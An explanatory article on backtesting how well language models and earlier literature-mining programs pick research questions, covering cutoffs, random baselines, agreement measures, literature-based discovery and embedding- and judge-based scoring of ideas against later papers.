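# Testing the choice of research questions against what later proved fruitful

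## What is a retrodictive test of question choice?

A retrodictive test of question choice, also called a backtest, measures how well a system picks research questions by having it choose as of a past date. The tester gives the system only the papers, grants or proposals that existed by that date. The system selects or writes the questions it would pursue, and the tester looks up what researchers did with those questions afterward. The system can be a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to produce more text), an older text-mining program, a simple rule such as "follow up the most cited papers", or a person. The term "backtest" comes from finance, where it means trying out a trading rule on old prices. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) applies the practice to research ideas.

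Such tests matter more now that AI agents do much of the work that follows the choice of question. These agents are language models that can search, write code and run it over many steps. They carry out experiments and draft papers, but people still mostly decide what to work on. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas. Researchers often use "taste" to mean the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out.

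### Answering a question and choosing one

Most benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare systems, supply the research question. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a question from a published study and checks whether the agent arrives at the study's main finding. *InquiTree* (2026) notes that designers of benchmarks built around running code usually fix the scientific goal in advance, which leaves the agent to work as a technician. An agent could get full marks on all such tasks without ever judging whether a question was worth studying.

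Designers have a decent reason for this, because when an agent picks its own question and then writes a poor paper, the fault may lie in the idea, the work or both. *Into the Unknown* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by taking each research direction from an existing paper's author, which isolates the skill of carrying out research. A test of choice has to isolate the skill of choosing a question, but it lacks an answer key. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, observe that in open-ended research the choice of direction comes before there is any objective to check it against.

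A backtest gets around both difficulties by leaving the rest to the research community. Later papers stand in for the key, since they record which of many possible directions researchers took, as Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, argue. And the system never has to run an experiment, so clumsy execution on its part can't drag down its score. (Trouble on the community's side can. A good question may sit idle for years because the telescope it needs is late.)

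### The procedure

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) sets out the procedure as a protocol, which was first tried on astronomy papers. Other designs follow nearly the same order of steps.

A test first needs a cutoff, the past date that separates what the system may use from what counts towards its score. Mao recommends going back at least four years, so that researchers have had time to act, but not so far that the earlier literature no longer resembles the modern field. A test can use many cutoffs. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used twelve monthly cutoffs for each of 52 machine-learning topics, giving 624 rounds of forecasting.

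The tester then collects only the material that existed at the cutoff. Li and colleagues sort papers by the day of first submission, so that a later revision doesn't place an old paper after the cutoff. The revised text can still contain things nobody knew at the cutoff, so it needs a separate check.

Next the system chooses questions, up to a fixed limit. Li and colleagues allow five ideas per round. Without a limit, a system could list every question in the field and be sure of including the good ones.

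Once the system has chosen its questions, the tester saves their exact wording, and their order if there is one, before anyone consults later work. Nobody may edit them afterwards. Mao treats this as the rule the whole test depends on, because people who keep revising a question bring it closer to what they have since learned about later work.

The outcome window opens only at this point. It is the period after the cutoff in which later work counts towards the score, and it needs an end because almost any sensible question gets some attention eventually. Published windows vary a lot in length. Li and colleagues use about four months and Jiang thirty. Zhong and colleagues, who froze their literature at the end of 2025, count papers from January to August 2026.

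A search program then finds the later papers whose text is closest to each question, and a judge, either a person or a language model, decides whether any of them took up the question. The simplest score is the share of chosen questions that later papers took up. Some scales are finer. For example, *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) sorts questions into answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, and not addressed.

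### Writing, picking and ranking

The choosing step can take three forms. In the first, free writing, the system composes its own questions or ideas, as in the tests by Jiang, by Li and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. This form is the closest to how a scientist comes up with questions from scratch. It is also the hardest to score, because no one can list all the right answers in advance and the score depends heavily on wording. Li and colleagues warn that a broad statement can match many later papers while containing very little that anyone could test.

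Picking is easier to score because the tester supplies the list. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, hide all papers from after the cutoff and ask which of a fixed set of directions is most likely to gain momentum. The difficulty is then in writing the list, because its writer may know how things turned out. Trehan and Chopra list only two directions, one from a paper's own suggestions for future work and one from a similar paper. They show each pair twice with the order swapped and count a model as agreeing with the author only if it picks the author's direction both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Their test is similar to a backtest but isn't one, because it scores models against the author's recommendation rather than later events.

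A system can also rank a field's open topics from most to least worth pursuing, and the tester compares that order with what followed. Tian and colleagues include a version in which the system ranks a fixed set of options for a hypothetical team planning its near-term work. A ranking gives more information than a single pick because it distinguishes a system that put the best topic second from one that put it last.

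### Papers, grants and proposals

Papers are plentiful and public, and they carry dates. Zhong and colleagues assembled between 30,264 and 94,674 of them for each of four research areas. Many papers also suggest future work, which makes them a ready but uneven source of open questions. Trehan and Chopra, for example, started from 41 papers and kept 19 after filtering. The main drawback is that a paper appears when the work is done, which may be years after the question was chosen.

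A grant record is written closer to the time when researchers choose their question. The US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health publish abstracts of the projects they fund. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines those abstracts together with the publications that the awards supported. A tester can use such records to compare what researchers planned to do with what came out of it.

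Public grant records leave out unsuccessful applications. Complete sets of proposals come closest to showing all the questions that researchers wanted to pursue, but funders usually keep the unsuccessful ones confidential. Qian and colleagues obtained complete sets of submissions from two universities. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, worked with 2,267 British applications in a computing environment cut off from the internet, and had only two sections of each. Even with access, a rejected proposal often has no outcome to score, because it wasn't funded and nobody did the work.

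### A worked example

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a program can pick good questions about sleep and memory. (The numbers here are invented.) She sets the cutoff at 31 December 2015 and gathers 400 open questions from review articles published by then. The program goes through the literature up to the cutoff and picks ten of the questions. She saves its list and has a judge check each question against papers from the outcome window, 2016 to 2020. Researchers took up seven of the ten in that period, so the program scores 70%.

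She then draws ten questions at random from the same 400 and puts them through the same steps with the same judge. The judge finds matches for six of them.

The random floor is the score that randomly chosen questions earn under the same procedure. One lottery draw gives only a rough estimate of it, so the tester has the judge go through all 400 questions. The judge finds that researchers took up 240 of them, or 60%. A random draw of ten therefore scores six on average, and about 38% of draws match or beat the program's score of seven. The program would have needed nine out of ten to make luck an unlikely explanation, since fewer than one draw in twenty scores nine or more.

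Suppose instead that researchers had taken up only 80 of the 400. The average draw would then score two, and fewer than one draw in a thousand would reach seven. The program's 70% would now be strong evidence that its selection did better than chance. The 70% therefore means very little without the floor. A busy field, a long window, a lenient judge or a loosely worded question can each raise the floor. Floors as high as 60% do occur. In Mao's astronomy test, later papers engaged with 73% of the questions that a template produced from randomly drawn papers.

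The judge adds an uncertainty of its own. Say a second judge goes over the program's ten questions and also finds seven matches, but reaches the same verdict as the first judge on only eight of the ten. Raw agreement is 80%. Yet two judges who each said yes to seven questions in ten at random would still agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

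κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why not ask experts, or wait?

Asking experts to rate the questions is quicker than building a backtest, but experts disagree a good deal. Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.24 between reviewers' ratings of the same grant applications, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The average was 0.38 among members of the funding panels.

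Even if experts agreed, they would be rating ideas that nobody had tried. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. A language model had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Before the work began, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.6. Afterwards the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. With so few projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the steeper fall in the model's scores is much harder to explain by chance. The later scores were still reviewers' opinions, though better informed, and they are enough to show that ratings of untried ideas can err in one direction for a whole class of ideas.

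The researchers in that study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, more than 4,000 hours in all. A backtest instead uses work that the field has already done. But judging a choice by its outcome can also be unfair. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable vaccine idea that researchers must abandon because of unexpected side effects, even though it wasn't a bad choice originally.

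The other alternative is a prospective test, which fixes choices today and scores them on work that does not yet exist. No system can have read that work in advance, but the test is slow. Mao fixed 200 astronomy questions in August 2026 that are not to be scored before 2031, when the systems that wrote them may be long out of use. Zhong and colleagues keep a running leaderboard that compares current proposals with the papers of coming publication cycles. A backtest can be scored immediately because the later work already exists. The tester can also repeat it at other cutoffs and in other fields, and test new systems on the same rounds as old ones.

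The test is fast, but it is vulnerable to contamination, which is any route by which knowledge from after the cutoff reaches the system or the people preparing the test. In the same way, someone who has overheard the result of a football match can confidently call the winner while watching the recording.

Survivorship bias is the error that arises when the record contains only questions that researchers pursued, finished and published. Similarly, someone who asks the owners of thriving restaurants how hard the business is will underestimate the difficulty, because the owners who failed are no longer there to ask.

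Nobody can measure a question's value directly, so testers use a proxy, which is a measurable outcome, such as citations, used in its place. A proxy can also depend on other things, just as the length of the queue outside a bakery depends on both the quality of its bread and whether there is a railway station next door.

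## What did such tests show before language models?

Programs that suggest research topics are much older than language models. In one respect they were easier to test on the past, because their builders computed each one only from papers dated before the cutoff, so it could not have learned the outcome from them. Most of these programs look for two things that researchers have studied separately and propose studying them together. This approach grew out of a hypothesis that one man worked out by reading.

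### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He worked from published articles, without patients or experiments of his own. Together, 25 medical articles supported the claim that fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, such as making it less viscous, and 34 others described how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. No citations pointed to the connection, so a specialist who knew one group of articles had little chance of coming across the other.

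One literature links A (fish oil) to B (the blood changes), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and nobody has yet written about A and C together. The link between A and C is then worth testing, but it may not be real, because A may change B too little to matter, or B may affect C less than reported.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, later tested Swanson's hypothesis by randomly assigning 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson cited an early report of the trial in support of his method because it concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance of cold. The trial was small and tested only one hypothesis. Swanson went on to publish other hypotheses, some with the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser, including a link between migraine and magnesium.

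### Time-sliced evaluation

Other researchers built programs around the same pattern, in a field they named literature-based discovery. To show that a program worked, many gave it only papers from before Swanson's article, started it on Raynaud's syndrome and looked for fish oil in the output. This was a backtest, but it had only one right answer, which the programmer already knew.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt, in *Evaluation of Literature-based Discovery Systems*, explain why finding an expected answer isn't enough. A program may return hundreds or thousands of terms, and one good term doesn't show whether the rest are any good. Their own program, LitLinker, connected migraine with magnesium, but magnesium was one of 545 terms it proposed. Programmers can also adjust the settings until the expected answer turns up. And if two programs both find fish oil, the test doesn't show which is better.

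Time-sliced evaluation checks a program's proposals against the papers published after a cutoff date, rather than against one famous example. In an early version from 2001, Hristovski and colleagues ran a program called BITOLA on papers about multiple sclerosis from 1990 to 1995 and checked its proposals against papers from 1996 to 1999. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt extended the test to ten randomly selected diseases, with a cutoff of 1 January 2004. For each disease, their answer key listed the terms, such as names of drugs and genes, that first appeared with it in papers over the next 31 months.

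They scored the program on precision, the share of its proposals that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key that it proposed. A tester needs both because a program that proposes everything gets perfect recall but very low precision.

They also calculated what luck could achieve. Suppose the program searches m terms, of which n are in the key, and proposes k of them. The probability that k randomly chosen terms include exactly i from the key is

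p(i) = C(n, i) × C(m − n, k − i) / C(m, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i things from n. For a fair comparison the tester should add up the probabilities for i and every higher number, because any one exact count is improbable when the list is long. In the example of the 400 questions about sleep and memory, m is 400, n is 240 and k is 10, and adding the terms from i = 7 to i = 10 gives the 38% chance of doing as well by luck.

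The method runs automatically and works for any disease. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt point out that it gives only a lower bound on precision, because a proposal that counts as wrong today may turn out right after the window closes. The key can also be too generous, because it records only that two terms appeared together. A paper reporting that a drug did nothing for migraine would count as a success for the program that proposed the link.

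*A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems* (2009), by the same two researchers, compared ways of ranking proposals. Simply counting the linking B terms worked best of the methods tested. Such a count favours terms that are common anyway.

### Materials that nobody had tested

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) ran a backtest whose proposals come closer to real research questions. They looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn a temperature difference into electricity.

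They used Word2vec, a program that learns to predict which words occur near a given word. As it learns, it assigns each word a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. "Iron" is closer to "steel" than to "organic", although the program was never taught any chemistry. Chemical formulas also count as words, so a researcher can measure how close each one is to "thermoelectric" and pick out close formulas that have never appeared in an abstract with that word or with related terms such as "thermopower".

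The compound CsAgGa2Se4, for example, tends to occur in the abstracts near words like "chalcogenide" (a class of compounds containing sulfur, selenium or tellurium) and "band gap" (a range of energies that electrons in the material can't have). Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and most need a band gap. The program uses the same kind of chain as Swanson, but it adds up many weak B terms instead of following a few strong ones.

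For the backtest, Tshitoyan and colleagues made 18 collections of abstracts with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018. They trained separate embeddings on each and listed the 50 untested materials closest to the word "thermoelectric". Within five years, researchers were on average eight times more likely to have studied a listed material as a thermoelectric than a randomly chosen untested one.

The random materials include many that a specialist would quickly reject. When Tshitoyan and colleagues chose the random materials only from those with a calculated band gap, the program's advantage fell from eightfold to threefold. The threefold figure better measures what the program adds, since anyone in the field could apply the band-gap rule without it.

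Of the top five materials from the 2009 cutoff, CuGaTe2 appeared in the literature as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is among the best known today. Papers suggested ReS2 and CdIn2Te4 as good thermoelectrics only eight or nine years after the cutoff, so a five-year window would have counted both as failures. The other two, HgZnTe and SmInO3, contain toxic or expensive elements, and nobody had studied them by the time of the 2019 paper.

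Unlike most backtests, this study also has some evidence about whether the suggestions were any good. Using embeddings trained on the full collection, Tshitoyan and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked untested materials that had a calculated power factor, an important part of how well a thermoelectric performs. The ten averaged 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, against 11.5 for all the untested candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. These figures don't depend on what researchers later found fashionable, but they are calculations, and the top group has only ten materials.

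Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the first 150 entries on their most recent list of "untested" materials, and found that researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics in papers outside the collection. If the collection also missed such papers for the older lists, some of the successes on those lists were materials that other scientists already knew about.

The trends were similar for solar-cell materials, ferroelectrics and topological insulators, which conduct electricity only on their surface. But "topological insulator" was too rare in the abstracts to get an embedding before 2011, so the program couldn't rank materials for that purpose until then. It can suggest new candidates for a property only after someone else has thought of the property and named it.

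### Predicting which topics will meet

A concept network applies the same idea to a whole field at once. Each node is a concept, usually a phrase of two or more words that a program has extracted from papers. A link joins two concepts when a paper mentions both in its title or abstract. The tester freezes the network at a past date, and the system ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked.

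Most studies score these rankings with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that researchers later linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that they didn't. Say a system ranks five pairs, and researchers later link the first and the third. Comparing each of the two linked pairs with each of the three unlinked pairs makes six comparisons. The first pair ranks above all three unlinked pairs and the third ranks above two of them, so five of the six comparisons are correct and the AUC is about 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

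Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built a network of 64,719 concepts and nearly 18 million links from 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning. The network was the basis of Science4Cast, a public contest held in 2021. According to one of the entries, *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022), contestants received the network as it stood in 2014 and in 2017. They could train on the known changes between those years before forecasting changes after 2017.

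The best methods reached an AUC of up to 0.93. When Krenn and colleagues asked which pairs would occur together in at least three papers, the AUC rose above 0.995. They call this pattern almost deterministic and report that they checked for leaked answers and duplicated data but found no explanation there.

Part of the explanation may be that popular concepts keep attracting links. One method, which needed no training, added the number of links each of the two concepts already had. It beat some of the machine-learning models, though never the best ones. Another method counted the neighbours that the two concepts shared, which is close to counting Swanson's B terms, and came near the top.

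The cutoff also lets through a little later information. Krenn and colleagues took their list of concepts from all the papers up to 2020, so the earlier networks contain nodes for phrases that researchers hadn't used yet. A forecaster in 2017 would not have known that these phrases were coming. One team gave these nodes the average features of concepts that had recently entered the network. The problem is easy to miss because the links have correct dates.

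### Predicting which pairs will be highly cited

Forecasting which topics researchers will study together doesn't show whether the work will prove fruitful, as Krenn and colleagues acknowledge. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tried to address this by predicting citations, a disputed proxy for the value of research. Their project, Impact4Cast, uses 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics. It links them using the 21 million papers, from a database of more than 92 million, that mention at least two of the concepts.

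Researchers trained a neural network on pairs of concepts that had no link in 2016, using the citations each pair had gathered by 2019. They then applied it to pairs without a link in 2019 and checked its predictions against data from 2022. The network received 141 measurements for each pair, such as how many neighbours the concepts had and how often work on them had been cited. The AUC was above 0.9 in most versions of the test, and it was 0.948 for finding pairs that would gather at least 100 citations.

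Researchers never join most pairs, and a pair that nobody joins gets no citations. A program could therefore score very well by predicting only which pairs would be joined. To check for this, Gu and Krenn kept only the pairs that researchers did join, and had the network separate those with at most five citations from those with at least 100. The AUC dropped to about 0.67, which is better than chance but means the network got about one comparison in three wrong, even though the two groups were far apart in citations.

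A high AUC is also a poor measure of how useful a list of suggestions is when successes are rare. Gu and Krenn's network has an AUC of 0.94. At one setting, it catches 83% of the pairs that go on to gather ten citations and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The average pair in their test gathered 0.029 citations, so no more than 0.29% of pairs can have reached ten. Out of 100,000 pairs, the network would flag at most about 240 successes along with nearly 10,000 other pairs, so fewer than one flagged pair in forty would be a success.

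A researcher would read only the top of the list, where the results are much better. The highest-ranked pairs gathered more than a thousand times the average number of citations. But the AUC does not measure the top of the list separately. A study reported by UC Santa Cruz (2024) also found a problem with using the AUC for link prediction in general. The AUC does not reflect mathematical limits that the study identified in a popular family of methods, and the study proposed a different measure.

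Gu and Krenn also had the network rank about 694 million pairs that had no link by January 2023. It ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" first, a pairing that Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

### Replaying the history of biochemistry

These tests all treat what researchers did next as the right answer. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues instead used a network to ask whether researchers had been choosing well. The nodes are biomolecules, and two are linked if a paper has connected them. They modelled science as a sequence of experiments, each of which tests one pair and may find a link.

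In this model, a strategy is a rule for how likely scientists are to try a given pair of molecules. It can favour molecules that already have many links, which represent important molecules, and it can favour pairs that lie close together in the known network, which represent safe choices. Rzhetsky and colleagues first worked out which strategy best fitted millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. It was a conservative one, in which scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, well-known molecules.

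They then ran thousands of other rules on a sample of the network to see how quickly each would uncover it. The scientists' own rule did well in young fields but was slow in mature ones, where riskier rules that repeated less work found links faster. Publishing failures also helped, since other scientists could then avoid repeating them.

Unlike an ordinary backtest, this scores a policy over many years and can give a strategy credit for choices that nobody made. But it relies on strong assumptions. The replay needs a finished network to uncover, and the only one available consists of links that scientists published, so a bolder strategy gets no credit for what it might have found in regions they never entered. The model also values every link equally, whether it leads to a cure or is merely a curiosity. Reducing an experiment to a pair of molecules also leaves out most of what makes some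 experiments hard, such as a missing instrument.

Later work supports the finding about conservatism more than the finding about what would work better. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* tracks known facts about compounds, genes and diseases that researchers could combine into new ones, much as Swanson did. Researchers combined only a small percentage of them, and did so at a higher rate when the facts were closer together in the citation network. That may reflect habit, but the study acknowledges that a lack of resources or negative results could explain many of the missing combinations. In drug development, *The clinical trials puzzle* estimates that the field reaches only 21 new targets a year because it keeps returning to proteins it has already tested. A single protein was a target for 175 drugs, or 17% of the total.

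*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, 2021) compared ways of choosing experiments by simulating scientists in an invented world. The researchers knew the truth about this world, so they avoided the problem of the incomplete record. The simulated scientists learned most about it when they chose experiments at random, rather than to confirm or refute a theory. However, nobody knows how closely the invented world resembles biochemistry.

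Some of the caution comes from incentives. James Evans, one of Rzhetsky's co-authors, suggested that institutions could reward groups for results, or fund scientists independently of any one project so that they can spread their risks (UChicago Medicine, 2015, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*).

### From a pair of concepts to a question

Nobody could investigate "renewable energy and cancer cell" as it stands, because a research question has to state what one is supposed to do to the other and what result would count against it. The thermoelectric lists come closer to being questions because the target word supplies the missing part, which is whether a material converts heat to electricity well.

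The looseness of pairs also affects the scoring. Gu and Krenn give the example of a 2020 paper on using a neural network to estimate background signal in microscope images. Their program extracts twelve concepts from it, which makes 66 pairs, and the paper's 38 citations count in full towards every pair. The pair "point source" and "biological structure" gets as much credit as the combination the paper was about. In the Science4Cast network, the ten concepts with the most links include "real world", "large scale" and "experimental result", which aren't research topics.

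Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt describe a case that shows how much work remains after a program has produced a pair. Wren and colleagues ran a program starting from cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and got back 19,718 terms. The third was chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug. The researchers, some of whom had medical training, then asked whether the drug reduces the thickening. They gave two groups of mice a substance that causes it and gave one group chlorpromazine as well. That group's hearts thickened significantly less. The program had supplied the pair, but the researchers chose which direction of effect to test, as well as the animal, the dose and the comparison.

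The experiment also produced evidence that the idea was right, which a time-sliced score does not provide. Anubhav Jain, who supervised the thermoelectric study with two colleagues, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm could find things that people "should study but haven't studied so far". The backtest measures only whether people later studied them. Nobody had tried HgZnTe by 2019, possibly because it contains mercury, so it counts as a failure. It would count as a failure even if it were an excellent thermoelectric that everyone had overlooked.

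## How is a freely written question scored against later papers?

When a program proposes a pair of concepts, scoring is simple, because a later paper either mentions both or it doesn't. A freely written question is harder to score, because two researchers can ask the same thing in completely different words, and questions that share most of their words can still differ in what they ask. The tester therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a later paper took up the question.

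There are two main ways to match a question to later papers. A program can compare the question's embedding with each paper's and count a match if they are similar enough, or a judge can read both texts and decide. Jiang's benchmark, HindSight, uses embeddings alone. IdeaForecastBench, by Li and colleagues, uses them only to find candidate papers for a judge. Both benchmarks score research ideas, which name a problem and an approach to it, rather than bare questions.

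### Matching by embedding

Jiang compared two ways of getting ideas out of the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B. In the retrieval system, the model started from a paper published before June 2023, looked up related earlier papers, picked out an open problem and proposed a method. In the baseline, it received only the name of a topic and an instruction to propose an idea. Each produced 100 ideas, ten for each of ten AI topics. The later record consisted of 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. (The model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have read some of the earliest ones.)

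Jiang used SPECTER2, a program trained on citation links to give related scientific papers similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. It processed the problem and method of each idea, and the title and abstract of each paper. Jiang measured similarity by treating two embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each idea, Jiang took the 20 most similar later papers and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.96.

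SPECTER2 gives most pairs of AI texts a similarity between 0.91 and 0.98, so matches have to be distinguished from non-matches within that narrow range. A threshold of 0.96 is therefore less strict than it sounds.

Each later paper also has an impact score:

h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

Here c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most cited gets 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading AI conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or 0 if it has no match.

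For example, suppose an idea matches two papers. The first has a c of 0.30 but didn't appear at a leading conference, so its impact is 0.18. The second has a c of only 0.01 but appeared at one, so its impact is 0.406. The idea scores 0.406, although the first paper has roughly thirty times as many citations.

Eighty-one percent of the retrieval system's ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the baseline's. The mean scores were 0.297 and 0.119. Jiang also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rate the ideas without seeing any later papers. Its overall ratings averaged 7.44 out of 10 for the retrieval system and 7.40 for the baseline. If there were no real difference between the two sets, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 58% of the time (p = 0.584).

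Jiang concludes that language models' ratings miss a real difference in how well ideas anticipate research. But although the overall ratings were tied, the judge rated the baseline's ideas higher on novelty (7.11 against 6.68) and expected impact (8.17 against 7.87), and the retrieval system's ideas higher on feasibility (7.68 against 7.09).

### What makes up the 2.5-fold gap

The retrieval system's mean score is 2.5 times the baseline's (0.297 against 0.119). An idea without a match scores zero, so each mean is the match rate multiplied by the average score of the matched ideas. The match rate was 0.81 for the retrieval system and 0.42 for the baseline, a ratio of about 1.9. The matched ideas averaged about 0.37 for the retrieval system and 0.28 for the baseline, a ratio of about 1.3. Most of the difference between the means therefore comes from how often an idea came close to any later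 paper, rather than from how important that paper was.

Some of the 1.3-fold part may come from the best-match rule, because an idea with more matching papers has more chances to match a conference paper. The retrieval system's ideas averaged 9.0 matching papers each and the baseline's 3.3. If those averages include the ideas with no match, the ideas that did match averaged about eleven for the retrieval system and eight for the baseline. About 8% of the later papers appeared at the seven conferences. If each match had an 8% chance of being a conference paper, eleven matches would include at least one 60% of the time and eight matches 49% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. This estimate is rough, because the actual scores are too high for an 8% chance per match, and a higher chance would make the ratio smaller.

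Citations hardly affect a typical score here, whether or not they are a good proxy for value. They have the larger weight in the formula, but a few papers have so many that nearly every other paper ends up close to zero after rescaling. The median score for the retrieval system was 0.403. A paper from outside the seven conferences could reach that only with two-thirds as many citations as the most cited of all 27,589 papers. The typical idea far more likely got 0.4 for resembling a conference paper and 0.003 for that paper's citations. Across the whole collection, the average impact is 0.03, and the conference term alone supplies about that much (8% of 0.4 is 0.032).

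The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. At 0.93 nearly every idea matches something, and the retrieval system's mean is only 1.1 times the baseline's. The ratio is 2.5 at 0.96 and 3.8 at 0.965. The retrieval system led at every threshold Jiang tried, which is decent evidence that its ideas were closer to later papers, but doesn't settle how much closer. Jiang chose 0.96 because it separated the two systems well and still left enough matches to analyse. Those reasons don't establish that a paper at 0.96 takes up an idea and a paper at 0.95 does not.

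The retrieval system's ideas may also be closer to later papers partly because of their style. They were based on particular papers, so they would tend to use the technical vocabulary found in abstracts. Some of the matches are convincing: an idea for an add-on module to control image generators had a similarity of 0.977 to IP-Adapter, a paper on such a module with 1,397 citations. One of the baseline's ideas, a game-theoretic framework for alignment among several AI agents, got 8 out of 10 from the judge but matched no later paper. Jiang considers it too broad to be a publishable contribution, which may well be right. But SPECTER2 mostly captures similarity of topic, as Jiang acknowledges, and it can't distinguish an idea that nobody pursued from one that somebody pursued and described in other terms.

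Among the retrieval system's ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang takes this as a sign that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Another possible explanation is that the score is higher for ideas closer to published work, and most published work extends what came before. An unusual idea is likely to be far from most later papers, so the correlation could be negative even if the judge rated novelty perfectly. Jiang acknowledges that the score may undervalue ideas that open new directions.

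The correlation is also weak. Its square is about 0.08, so judged novelty is associated with only about 8% of the variation in the ideas' rank order. For the baseline's ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Ratings from human experts would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the experts' novelty ratings also fell as the score rose, the scoring would be a more likely cause than a weakness peculiar to language models.

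### Why keep only the best match?

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; a different Jiang) also keeps only the best match. An embedding search finds the ten later papers closest to a proposal, a language model rates how well each aligns with the proposal from 1 to 10, and the highest rating becomes the score.

They argue that a good proposal needs to anticipate only one real line of work. Say a precise proposal gets a 9 for one paper and a 2 for each of the other nine, while a generic proposal gets a 5 for each of the ten. Averaging would favour the generic proposal, 5 to 2.7, but taking the maximum puts the precise one ahead, 9 to 5.

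This is a good argument against averaging, but if the judge's ratings contain random errors, the highest of ten is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Using the maximum also only partly removes the advantage of fashionable topics, which have more papers for a question to come close to. Wang and colleagues accept that a model trained purely to raise this score would drift towards mainstream research.

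The test by Wang and colleagues also gives the model much of what a test of question choice should measure. The model receives a research question that a program extracted from a later paper, under instructions not to give away the paper's key ideas. One model scored 63.0 with both the question and earlier papers, 62.6 with only the question, and 51.3 with only the papers. The score therefore has more to do with planning how to answer a given question than with choosing one.

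The score can also be the similarity of the best embedding match, with no threshold. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Discovery System for Networking Research*, generated ideas about computer networks from papers published up to 2024. They scored each idea's practicality as its highest similarity to any method from 157 papers published in 2025. They reasoned that such papers usually describe working prototypes, so an idea that resembles one can probably be built.

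Every idea has a nearest paper, so no idea can fail this test outright. The scores hardly vary, ranging from 0.828 to 0.857 across three language models and three areas of networking. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as consistent performance, but it could equally mean that the measure doesn't distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

Their own novelty scores suggest that 0.83 isn't hard to reach. They count an earlier method as similar to an idea if the similarity is above 0.8, and between 1.3% and 5.3% of earlier methods met that threshold. If the 157 papers from 2025 each described one method and were no closer to the ideas than the earlier methods were, two to eight of them would still score above 0.8. So a best match a little above 0.8 is roughly what we would expect without any foresight. Without a random floor, we can't tell how good 0.83 is.

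### Matching by judge

A language-model judge can detect differences that an embedding blurs, such as whether a paper tests a method or merely mentions it. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that this helps. They had models write the title and abstract of a future paper from the earlier papers that had most influenced it, and measured how similar the result was to the real abstract. They then checked several similarity measures against 250 similarity rankings by experts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.27 to 0.40 for measures based on shared wording or on embeddings. The correlation between one expert and another was 0.53.

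Judged scores also need to be compared with a baseline. On Ajith and colleagues' scale from 1 to 10, abstracts written by GPT-4o averaged 4.71, while handing back one of the influential earlier papers it had been given, chosen at random, scored 4.31. GPT-4o therefore did only slightly better than copying, and its 4.71 doesn't show that it had anticipated nearly half of a future paper. GPT-5 reached 5.64, a clearer improvement.

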